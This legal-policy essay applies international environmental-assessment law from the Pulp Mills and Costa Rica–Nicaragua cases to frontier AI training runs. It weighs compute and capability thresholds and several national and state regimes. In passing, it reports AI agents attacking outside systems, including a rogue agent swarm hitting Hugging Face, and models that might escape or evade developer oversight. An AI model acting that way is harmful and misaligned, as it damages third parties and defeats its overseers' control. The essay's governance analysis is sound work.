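By day 300 the company knows more about the model than at any earlier stage, and the possible harm is widest because people outside the company can use it. Some policymakers therefore want to assess models just before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed American framework whose central requirement is an evaluation at that point by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline.

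State A has a respectable legal argument for treating the release as the project. Costa Rica's late studies failed because they assessed stretches of road already built, while a study before release assesses a danger from customers that has not yet arisen. If the release is the project, the study is on time. The argument's weakness is that it treats the release as a separate project, although a company trains a model for 120 days in order to use it, just as Botnia poured concrete in order to run a mill. The argument also leaves out the eight months of internal use and the chance of theft.

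After release, control depends on where the weights are. If the company keeps them on its servers, State A can still order it to withdraw or change the model. If the company publishes them, anyone can fine-tune a copy, and only the fine-tuner's own state can intervene. The European rules treat a fine-tuner as the maker of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. For the example run, a third is about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, or 40 days' work for all 100,000 accelerators, which hardly any fine-tuner would reach. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), another law firm's note, reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly changed a published model's abilities with far less than a third of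 the computation. State A's last useful opportunity to assess the risk from other people's fine-tuning is therefore before the company publishes the weights.

### One assessment or several

A single assessment before day 0 would satisfy paragraph 161 and be simple to administer, but the model's abilities would still be uncertain. A cautious official might find a risk in every run. An optimistic one might find none, which would end State A's duties to notify and consult before anyone had tested the model. A single assessment at release would be based on better evidence but come too late to influence most of the important choices.

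The alternative is a staged assessment, in which the company first studies the whole plan and then updates the study at each point where it could still stop. In the example run, those points would come before day 0, before staff begin using the checkpoint on day 60, before post-training in State B, and before release. The 2015 judgment gives this approach some support. The Court held that Costa Rica still owed an assessment for any further works on the road that carried a risk, and it took note of Nicaragua's promise to make a new study before any substantial expansion of its dredging. It also repeated from Pulp Mills that the duty to assess is continuous, with monitoring where necessary throughout the life of the project.

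The support is limited, because the Court did not order the new dredging study, and monitoring a mill's effluent is not the same as deciding again whether to run the mill. Each step also does not need a new procedure. Argentina argued that Uruguay should have told the river commission separately that Botnia's mill would draw water from the river. The Court disagreed, because the extraction was an integral part of putting the mill into operation. If State A's first study covers post-training properly, an update is enough.

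Companies already work in stages to some extent. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company policies typically provide for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs and tests had produced more evidence. OpenAI had thus set itself a decision point in the middle of development, though it could have removed it.

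A familiar danger of staged assessment is that officials may decide at first that it is too soon to judge the risks, and later that the company has already spent too much to stop. By day 120 the company has paid for pre-training, and officials will find it hard to recommend throwing the model away. One remedy is for the first assessment to name the test results that would stop internal use or post-training. With that condition, staged assessment is the better choice. The first study should come before pre-training and cover everything the company plans to do up to and including release.

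### Splitting a project

A developer or a government can also avoid an assessment by project splitting, which means dividing one project into parts that each seem too minor to need one. Suppose State A required an assessment for every run above 10^27 operations. The company could train for 60 days, save the weights, and call the remaining 60 days a new run on an existing model. Each half would use about 5.2 × 10^26 operations and fall below the threshold. Projects can also be split across a border. State A might assess a model before post-training and find that it has limited capabilities and is fairly harmless, while State B treats post-training as a minor adjustment to someone else's product and requires no assessment.

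The European rules largely prevent a company from splitting the continued development of its own model into separate projects. As Orrick explains, any later development by the original provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model. Customary law has no such express rule. An affected state would have to derive one from two rulings of the International Court of Justice. The Court refused to separate the mill from its foundations, and it judged Route 1856 on the scale of the whole road, although parts followed existing tracks. Regional law supports the same approach. In 1999 the European Union's Court of Justice faulted Ireland for using size thresholds that let developers avoid environmental assessment by splitting their projects.

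These precedents work best against a single government that splits a project within its own territory. When a project is split between two states, each can truthfully say that it assessed everything it controlled. State A's study should therefore cover the post-training the company plans to do abroad, since State A can ask the company about it before day 0. State B can protect itself by refusing to let post-training start until the company hands over that study.

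## Deciding whether a run needs an assessment

State A must do a full study only if the run carries a risk of significant transboundary harm, and its officials have to find out whether it does before the company starts. The International Court of Justice has never given governments a checklist for this screening. The best guide is how its judges screened a road and a dredging programme in 2015.

### The road and the dredging

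The International Court of Justice considered the nature, size and planned location of Costa Rica's Route 1856. It noted that the road was long and close to the river, that about half of the riverside stretch was entirely new, and that builders would often be working on slopes, which made erosion more likely. Hurricanes, tropical storms and earthquakes could make the erosion worse. The Court treated the two protected wetlands as a sign that the surroundings were especially easy to damage.

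An official with the building plans and a good map could have collected most of this evidence in a week. It was enough to require a full assessment, even though Nicaragua later failed to prove that the road had done significant harm. A state therefore needs much less evidence to show that an assessment was required than to show damage.

Costa Rica also argued that the river already carried a heavy load of sediment. Costa Rica still had to carry out an assessment, although the road's small share of the load helped defeat Nicaragua's claim of actual harm. A developer who says that other dangerous models are already on the market is making much the same argument, and it should count for little at the screening stage.

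Nicaragua studied the dredging in 2006 to learn how it would affect Nicaragua's own environment, but the study also covered the flow of the Colorado River. A study made for domestic purposes can thus serve as screening if it also considers effects on the neighbouring state. However, the Court based its view of the 2006 plan partly on expert evidence that the two governments produced years later, during the lawsuit. A government deciding whether to let a project start does not have such evidence.

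The Court found that Costa Rica had breached the duty to assess, but it made no separate finding of breach over the preliminary check, which Costa Rica could not prove it had done. It is therefore unclear whether a state commits a breach by failing to do this check for a project that turns out to be harmless. A government can avoid the question by keeping a dated record of the check.

### What counts as a risk

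The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) define risk, a term the 2015 judgment leaves undefined, to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission explains that significant harm must be measurable by factual standards and more than detectable, but need not be serious or substantial. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, adopted the same two-part definition for the environment of areas that belong to no state, and added long-term effects to it.

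The Commission describes risk as the combined effect of an accident's probability and the magnitude of its harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A 50 per cent chance of $20 million in damage and a 1 in 10,000 chance of $100 billion in damage both give an expected loss of $10 million, and both could fall within the definition. A 1 in 10,000 chance of $20 million in damage gives an expected loss of $2,000. The Commission excludes cases like this, where harm is very unlikely and would be significant but not disastrous.

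The Commission did not require states to multiply the probability of harm by its severity, and it gave no figure for how low a "low probability" of disaster may be. This hardly matters for a paper mill, but it may decide whether an AI training run needs an assessment, because well-informed people disagree enormously about how likely an AI disaster is.

The Commission resolves such disagreement by asking what "a properly informed observer" knew or ought to have known at the time. If no such observer could have foreseen the danger, the activity carried no risk in the legal sense, even if harm followed. If one could have, the activity carried a risk even if the operator was unaware of the danger or underestimated it. The duty also includes identifying risky activities, so State A cannot simply wait for companies to come forward.

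Developers' own publications are good evidence of what an informed observer knows. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. After that, the government of a country where such runs take place would find it hard to claim that nobody could have seen a reason to check.

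### What replaces distance and sediment

A training run's distance from the border is of almost no use in deciding whether it needs an assessment. The 2001 Articles cover harm to other states, including those that don't share a border with the state of origin, and a model's effects can travel over a network to any country.

Officials can apply the judges' other questions to training runs by looking at different facts. The size of the road corresponds to the amount of computation and, more importantly, to the skills the model will probably have. The slope down to the river corresponds to the ways harm could leave the data centre, whether through a network connection during testing, theft of the weights, or customer access. The sensitive surroundings are hospitals and water utilities that run old software. The hurricanes correspond loosely to a determined foreign intelligence service, which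 the company does not control and which could make the harm worse.

No ministry can investigate all this for every model, so governments look for a simple trigger, such as a numerical threshold. The Commission considered attaching a list of hazardous activities to its Articles but decided against it, because it expected any list to be incomplete and soon outdated as technology changed. It also thought that risk depends mostly on the particular application, its context and the manner of operation. It left states free to make lists in their own laws and agreements.

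A national list cannot settle whether international law requires an assessment. Costa Rica argued that its domestic law exempted emergencies from assessment. The Court replied in paragraph 157 that national law helps determine what an assessment contains, but not whether a state must make one. If a run falls just below the threshold in State A's statute, State A still has to consider whether the run is dangerous to other countries.

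### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The example run uses about 104 times the European figure and ten times the Californian one. At 10^20 operations per second, it passes the Californian threshold on its twelfth day.

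Unlike any measure of what the model can do, a compute threshold has the major advantage of using a figure that the company knows before the run starts and that officials can roughly check against the number of chips and the power supply.

But a fixed computation threshold misses a growing number of dangerous runs as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^26 in a little over two years and 10^25 in a little over four. A company can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which transfers some of the large model's abilities for a fraction of the computation.

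Compute thresholds also cover harmless runs. A company might use 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that translates and summarises documents. European law lets the company argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and lets the European Commission designate models that fall below it. This brings the European approach closer to what customary law requires, because officials can correct the threshold's errors in both directions. The company's run would fall below California's threshold, although any danger it posed to a third country would be the same.

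### Developers' capability thresholds

Several AI companies have written policies that list dangerous abilities and what the company will do when a model acquires them. The highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, is "Critical". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026), a Spanish-language news report citing The Verge, describes a Critical model as one that can, without human help, find flaws that a program's makers do not know about and build working attacks that exploit them in well-protected real systems.

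In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then in development, might reach this level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical. The previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated one level lower, at High. According to Infobae, GPT-6 Cyber built working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many servers and phones. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so for 166 with the same test system. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself.

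A capability threshold is much closer to the legal question than a compute threshold, because it describes something the model could do to someone. But it has two serious weaknesses as a trigger for an assessment. Testers can apply it only once the model exists, and the assessment should come before pre-training. The company also defines the threshold, runs the tests and can change both.

"Critical" would in any case be too high a threshold for a duty that begins at significant harm. Many hospitals are not well protected, and an attacker working with a model does not need it to act without human help. A model that reaches High could therefore be enough to require State A to carry out an assessment.

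Infobae reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its protective filters on, refused every task in a test that used known flaws in common server programs, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of them. A company will naturally ask officials to screen its model with the filters on. Officials should mostly refuse, because one purpose of the full assessment is to find out whether the filters work, and a company could otherwise avoid that assessment by promising good filters. An exception seems fair for features that define the project, such as a model's permanent lack of a network connection.

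### Forecasts made before the run

The remaining option is to predict the model's abilities in advance. Developers already predict one quantity, perplexity, fairly well by extrapolating from their small test models. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average −ln *p* that pre-training reduces. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

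In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that all developers use perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to define shared capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

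Another problem is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text in general, whereas an official screening a run needs to know whether the model will be able to, for example, break into a water utility. Two models with equal perplexity may differ greatly in that skill after different post-training. A perplexity forecast can therefore miss a dangerous ability, or lead officials to expect one that never develops.

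Even so, a company can reach a judgement about a run before it begins. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November that American law should require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. He also said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Both the proposal and the delay are evidence against a government's claim that screening before day 0 is impossible, though neither is state practice.

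### Screening the example run

Suppose the company's previous model used 10^26 operations and the company rated it High for cybersecurity. Officials in State A learn of the new run when the company reserves the 100,000 accelerators. The run is far above both compute thresholds, which is a reason to examine it closely but does not show that it is dangerous.

The officials then ask for the company's forecasts and for results from tests of the previous model with its refusals switched off. The new run uses ten times as much computation, and OpenAI's cybersecurity models moved from High to Critical from one version to the next. The officials cannot know that this model will do the same, but a properly informed observer would take the possibility seriously.

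Next they list the ways the run could cause harm outside the company. For the first 60 days, the main one is theft of a checkpoint. From day 60, the company's staff use the model, and if they connect it to the internet, it might attack outside systems, as an OpenAI model did during testing in 2026. From about day 300, customers can misuse it.

Whether State A must require an assessment may depend on whether the law covers harm from misuse, which is unsettled. If State A follows the Commission and counts only harm that flows physically from the activity itself, it can exclude misuse by thieves and customers and consider only the chance that the model breaks out on its own and causes physical damage abroad. Whether that chance is enough to require an assessment is a close question, and the answer depends heavily on how much network access the staff intend to give the model. If misuse counts,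 an assessment is clearly required, because a model with these skills could do significant harm in any country with poorly protected hospitals. State A should therefore require an assessment unless it is prepared to defend the narrow reading in court.

The officials write down what they asked, what the company told them and why they reached their conclusion, and they date the note before day 0. Making this record takes little effort, as it would have for Costa Rica.

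Suppose a second company in State A plans the translation model of 2 × 10^25 operations. The company forecasts that the model will be much less capable than earlier models that showed no dangerous skills in any test, and the model will have no access to other software. The officials can record that they found no risk of significant harm and need not require a full assessment, much as Nicaragua did not need one for its dredging.

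That conclusion holds only as long as the facts stay the same. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and says that its Articles would apply from then on. If a test halfway through training shows that the translation model can write working attacks, State A has to screen the run again.

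## How far national law decides what an assessment contains

Once State A's officials conclude that a run needs a full impact assessment, they have to decide what the company or the government should study. In paragraph 205 of Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice said that general international law does not "specify the scope and content" of an assessment, and left each state to decide them.

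### Argentina's argument and paragraph 205

Argentina and Uruguay agreed that the Botnia mill needed an assessment but disagreed about what the assessment had to cover. Argentina relied on the Espoo Convention, which lists minimum contents, and on the Goals and Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment, which the UN Environment Programme adopted in 1987. It argued that Uruguay's studies fell short of these standards because they left out some of the mill's potential effects and did not compare alternative sites. Uruguay replied that a state need only assess possible harm to the people, property and environment of other states, and need not assess remote or purely speculative risks.

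The Court rejected Argentina's argument. Neither state had joined the Espoo Convention. The UN principles were not binding, and Uruguay had to take them into account only because the 1975 treaty on the river referred to the guidelines of international technical bodies. The principles also name no minimum components and call only for detail in proportion to a project's likely environmental significance.

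Each state therefore decides what an assessment contains, either in its legislation or "in the authorization process for the project". It must take into account the project's nature and size, its likely adverse impact, and the need to exercise due diligence in conducting the assessment.

The Court applied this rule generously to Uruguay. On alternative sites, it noted that the UN principles call for a description of practical alternatives only "as appropriate", and that Botnia had also compared four sites in 2003. Botnia had ruled out one for its limited fresh water and its importance to birds, and another partly because the river ran too low in the dry season. Botnia used a two-dimensional computer model of the river and Argentina a three-dimensional one, and the Court saw no need to examine in detail which was scientifically sounder.

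Critics think this leaves states too much freedom. In the 2015 case, Judge Dalveer Bhandari wrote separately in favour of minimum international standards for the content of assessments. Still, paragraph 205 does not let a state study whatever it likes. A government that assessed only a data centre's cooling water would be ignoring the nature of a frontier training run, and its neighbours could fairly argue that it had not exercised due diligence. They would find it much harder to insist on a particular test of the model's hacking skills.

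The rule also assumes that a state has a law or a permit procedure that can set the assessment's content. Uruguay had both. Most governments have no permit procedure for training runs, and where they also have no AI legislation, nobody has decided what an assessment should contain. State A would then have only the general standard of due diligence to work from, and a court would judge its choices afterwards.

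### Whether an AI race is an emergency

A statute exempting AI companies would not release State A from a duty to assess, because national law decides only what an assessment contains (2015 judgment, para. 157). State A might instead claim an emergency, as Costa Rica did over its road. The International Court of Justice left open whether a real emergency could excuse a state from assessing or only postpone the assessment until the danger has passed (paras. 158–159).

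The Court had three other reasons for rejecting Costa Rica's claim, besides the late emergency decree and the years of construction. The territorial dispute was already before the Court, which soon ordered provisional measures. The road reached only part of the area Costa Rica said it might have to evacuate. And Costa Rica had not shown an imminent threat of fighting in the regions the road crossed.

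Suppose State A says that its rival, State C, is about to train a more capable model and that any delay would put State A at a military disadvantage. Most of the Court's reasons would count against this claim. The company in State A plans the run for months before day 0, so officials have time to carry out the assessment. The race has no obvious end and every leading developer has competitors, so if competition alone were an emergency, almost no frontier run would need an assessment. Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training also makes it harder to argue that a leading developer cannot spare the time.

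State A would have a better case if State C were already using a new model to attack State A's hospitals, and State A needed a comparable model to find and repair the flaws being exploited. The threat would be immediate and the run would be a direct response to it. Even so, postponing the study would be more fitting than a full exemption. State A could let pre-training start, then finish the study before the company's staff begin using the model on day 60.

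General international law also has a defence of necessity, which can excuse a breach when a state has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Hungary pleaded it in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) after abandoning its part of a dam project on the Danube. The Court accepted that the defence exists but found that the peril was not imminent, that Hungary had other ways to deal with it, and that Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. A government that had subsidised its own companies' race to build more capable models would also face the objection that it had helped to bring the situation about.

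### What the European Union requires

If a company's general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, the European Union's AI Act requires the company to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use.

The Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show compliance, requires signatories always to consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories assess these risks during development as well as at release, and normally send a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office before putting it on the market. The Commission can test a model itself, ask the company to restrict or withdraw it,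 and fine the company if it refuses.

For an affected state outside the Union, the Act's main weakness is its definition of systemic risk, which refers to a significant impact on the Union market. The Act also requires companies to assess risks "at Union level". An attack on water utilities in Kenya would not obviously qualify, although a model able to carry one out could usually attack European utilities too. The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so if a company trained a model in a member state and sold it only outside the Union, the Act could leave that member state without an assessment, even though it was the state of origin.

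### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk much more precisely. According to the copy in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

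California's definition has no territorial limit, so deaths abroad count. But it excludes many incidents that would be significant harm under international law. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital network in another country and ten patients die. The death toll is below California's threshold. Even if a hundred had died, the attack would probably not count as a cyberattack without human oversight, because people directed it.

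A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a general framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of that model. The framework must also cover models that only employees use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight (Carnegie Endowment 2025). Every three months by default, the developer sends the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

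In the example run, staff start using the model on day 60, so the office might not receive its first summary until about day 150. The published summaries could come as late as day 300. Nothing has to reach the state before pre-training.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the Act's definition of catastrophic risk and its rules on frameworks and transparency reports match California's. The main difference is who oversees the companies. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), New York will give this role to DIGIT, a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. A research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks and will independently test advanced systems.

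Illinois signed its own law, SB 315, in July 2026. It also uses California's definition, but Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The version the Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) starts the audits in 2028 and bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer. From 2027, a large developer must also file a statement before it develops a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, not risk.

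California's legislature has also considered bills about the auditors. In their 2025 versions, AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models that developers chose to submit.

### The federal position and China

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report planned training runs above 10^26 operations, their security measures and the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In November 2026, Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), another law firm's note, described the three state laws as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting, and said that majorities in Congress were promising federal legislation.

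If Congress overrode California's law and the other state laws without replacing them, American companies would no longer have to publish these assessments. Any customary duty of the United States to assess would remain, because it does not depend on domestic law. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, but for the same reason that exclusion could not excuse the United States from any duty to assess a model it trained for its own use.

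China's 2023 measures on generative AI services address a different kind of danger. A provider whose public service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm, and in practice regulators examine the service before it opens. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk, from subversive content to discrimination and breaches of privacy, and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The measures cover services to the public in mainland China and exclude research and development that offers no such service, so they leave out pre-training, internal use and harm in other countries. Chinese regulators do, however, have more power to stop a release than regulators in California.

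### Whether a company's own document is enough

Companies write most of the documents that these laws require, which is not a problem in itself. Botnia prepared the study of its own mill, and the International Court of Justice accepted Botnia's comparison of sites. The International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 Articles says that operators normally conduct assessments under guidelines from the state. It adds that the state should name an authority to evaluate the assessment on its behalf and should accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

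According to Uruguay, its environmental agency kept asking the companies for more information and proposed approval only once it was satisfied. Argentina disputed the quality and timing of the studies, but an official body had at least examined them and could have refused.

No official in California has to do the same for a model. The emergency services office receives summaries but does not have to approve them. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a document, makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The electricity for the example run would cost about $20 million at five cents per kilowatt-hour, so the penalty alone would hardly deter a company that wanted to skip the work.

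Outside audits are a weaker check than they might seem. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move away from relying solely on documents that developers write, but the auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. A developer could therefore set a lenient threshold for danger, apply it faithfully and pass. The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary for the audit, while state officials receive a report from which the company may remove trade secrets and security details.

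New York's review goes further, but it covers frameworks, which describe a company's general methods and may not mention the next run. The European system comes closest to the Commission's condition, since officials receive a report on a particular model and can act on it. But the full report arrives near release, long after pre-training has ended.

State A would have a weak argument if it replied that paragraph 205 lets it choose the procedure, and that it has chosen publication by the company with penalties for false statements. No court has ruled on this argument, but the same paragraph requires due diligence in conducting the assessment, and a government that never reads the study cannot know whether anyone exercised it. State A could add that its officials know less about the model than the company's engineers do, but they can hire outside specialists, as New York plans to do through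 Binghamton.

A company's document should therefore count as State A's assessment only if State A asks for it before pre-training, requires it to cover harm in other countries, and has someone with authority examine it and accept or reject its conclusions. State A could do this without a new bureaucracy by adding a section on foreign harm to the framework it already requires and having a small expert team review each planned run.

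In a federal country, the document must also reach the national government, which is responsible to other states for the conduct of its regions and has to send any notification. California's law keeps the summaries on internal use confidential, restricts them to officials with a specific need to know, and does not expressly provide for sending them to the federal government.

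## What an assessment of a training run would contain

Each state decides what its assessments contain, but a government that has never assessed a training run can start from the nine items in Appendix II of the Espoo Convention, which every assessment under the convention must include. The UN Economic Commission for Europe, which oversees the convention, describes them as minimum standards.

The list in Appendix II binds only the convention's parties, and even they would not automatically apply it to AI, because the separate appendix of covered projects includes large pulp mills and oil refineries but not AI training. Parties can, however, agree to treat an unlisted project as if it were listed. UNECE (2000) notes that Appendix II prescribes the contents of an assessment only in general terms, which makes the list fairly easy to adapt.

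Developers already write documents that contain some of the same information. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its test results and safeguards. A risk report, such as the one that signatories of the European Code of Practice send to the AI Office, gives the company's overall judgement of the dangers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the method to older safety-critical industries.

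### The activity and its purpose

For a mill, this item covers the product, the annual output, the bleaching process and the water the plant takes in and discharges. Botnia planned to make about a million tonnes of pulp a year from eucalyptus.

For a training run, the company would state the number of chips and operations, the number of parameters, the sources of the data, the place and date of each stage, and whether it will publish the weights. Officials can check some of these figures against each other. If the model in the example run has two trillion parameters and uses all of them for every token, 1.04 × 10^27 operations are enough to train it on about 87 trillion tokens. A company that reported having only a tenth of that data would need to explain the difference.

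The European Union's criteria for systemic risk come closest to this item. According to Kierans and colleagues, they include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, the amount of computation, and the kinds of input and output. Public documents contain much less. Şimşek notes in *Information is Physical*, a working paper on the environmental costs of AI, that most makers of recent commercial frontier models have not disclosed their energy use or even basic facts such as parameter counts. State A would have to demand this information and could keep some of it confidential.

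The stated purpose of a training run determines which alternatives count as reasonable. If the purpose is to build the most capable model in the world, no smaller run counts as an alternative, but if it is to sell a better programming assistant, a smaller or narrower model might be enough. State A should therefore ask what customers will use the model for.

### Alternatives, including not proceeding

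Botnia's 2003 comparison of four sites shows what this item involves for a mill. La Paloma and Paso de los Toros were short of fresh water, and Paso de los Toros also had competing users and poor infrastructure. Nueva Palmira was close to homes, recreation areas and culturally important places. Fray Bentos had a large volume of water to dilute the effluent, access for ships and a local workforce. Argentina considered Fray Bentos a bad choice because the river sometimes flows backwards there and the largest settlement on the river is nearby.

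The evidence for this comparison came from a 2006 study for the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank body that lent money to the project. Botnia's reasons were easy to check, since anyone can measure a river in the dry season. An assessment of a training run should also give reasons that are easy to check.

A run's location matters much less than a mill's, because a model has the same abilities wherever the chips are. Location does affect pollution. Şimşek reports that training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 433 megawatt-hours of electricity and caused 24.7 tonnes of operational emissions, roughly 0.057 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the example run would emit about 23,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 160,000 tonnes if it ran on gas power. But the choices that affect a foreign hospital mostly concern the run's design, and State A should ask the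 company to consider at least four of them.

The company could train at a smaller scale. On the same chips, a run of 3 × 10^26 operations would take 35 days and cost about $6 million in electricity, plus the use of the chips, which is worth much more. The results would help show how quickly dangerous skills grow with computation, giving State A better evidence for its decision about the larger run.

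The developer could also do the same training with stronger containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the responsible approach at present is to train frontier models with no live internet access. This probably has a commercial cost, because a model that never practises on the live internet may be worse at using it.

Delay is worth considering if the company will use the time, for example to finish separating its servers from the internet. Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training shows that this is a realistic option. According to InfoCom, Anthropic told journalists that it decided on the delay independently of any safety incidents. OpenAI said that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. State A can reduce that disadvantage by asking the same of every developer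 on its territory, though it can do little about developers abroad.

Finally, the company could filter dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The model in the example run is also almost 300 times larger than the models tested. Filtering would be harder for hacking, because the knowledge used to break into a program is also used to repair it.

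Appendix II also calls for considering the option of not proceeding at all, which gives a baseline. For a mill, the baseline is the river without the mill, and for a training run it is customers continuing to use the company's previous model. The company will object that its competitors would train a dangerous model anyway, which concerns the combined risk from several developers.

No existing document covers this item well. System cards describe the model the company built and usually leave out the ones it decided not to build. Public announcements of pauses come closest, but companies write them after deciding to pause.

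### The surroundings likely to be affected

Argentina measured the speed and direction of the River Uruguay's current at ten depths for about a year. Argentina and Uruguay agreed that the water near Fray Bentos often reverses or stagnates, but disagreed about what this meant for the mill's effluent.

The surroundings of a training run are the computers and institutions that the model, a thief or a customer could reach. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents in the following months. Geographic distance from the training run would not have helped to identify those institutions beforehand.

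State A's officials can use internet scans to estimate how many hospitals and water utilities in each region run old software, and they can identify countries where few people are available to repair a system after an attack. Reports by national cybersecurity agencies come closest to providing this information, because developers' documents tend to cover possible attackers in more detail than possible victims.

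In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice could assume that the joint river commission had considered the river's capacity to absorb waste when it set water quality standards. No international body has set a comparable standard for the cyberattacks a hospital network can withstand.

### The impact and its significance

In the dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a mill that discharged waste every day, the two states argued about phosphorus, dissolved oxygen, dioxins and an algal bloom in February 2009, and the judges compared the mill's discharges with prescribed limits. A training run is more like a chemical plant, which may operate safely for years and then have an accident.

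For such projects, UNECE's 2000 paper suggests adding the information that a related treaty, the Industrial Accidents Convention, requires. That information includes a representative set of accident scenarios, with the likelihood of each, its consequences and how quickly it could develop. For the example run, the scenarios would be the ones officials listed during screening, which were theft, escape and misuse.

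Estimating the impact requires a test of the model's skills, and also estimates of how many attacks would be attempted and how many would succeed with and without the model. For example, if 200 criminal groups a year try to shut down a hospital abroad and 2 per cent succeed without the model, there are four successful attacks. If the model raised the success rate to 5 per cent, there would be ten, so the run would add six. These numbers are invented, but experts could investigate the real ones and dispute each other's estimates.

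System cards come closest to this item, although they usually cover only the model's abilities. According to OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, the company's Safety Advisory Group found that neither model reached the High level in biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. That rating helps OpenAI choose its safeguards, but a foreign health ministry would not know from it how many more attacks to expect.

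Judging significance is harder without agreed limits like those for effluent. OpenAI's proposed perplexity thresholds might eventually serve as limits of a sort. InfoCom reports that the criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as a model's abilities grow. These limits would apply to the model and its safeguards, so State A would still have to estimate the harm to other countries.

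### Mitigation

In Pulp Mills, mitigation meant cleaner production and effluent treatment. The International Court of Justice found no evidence that the mill failed to comply with best available techniques in its discharges per tonne of pulp.

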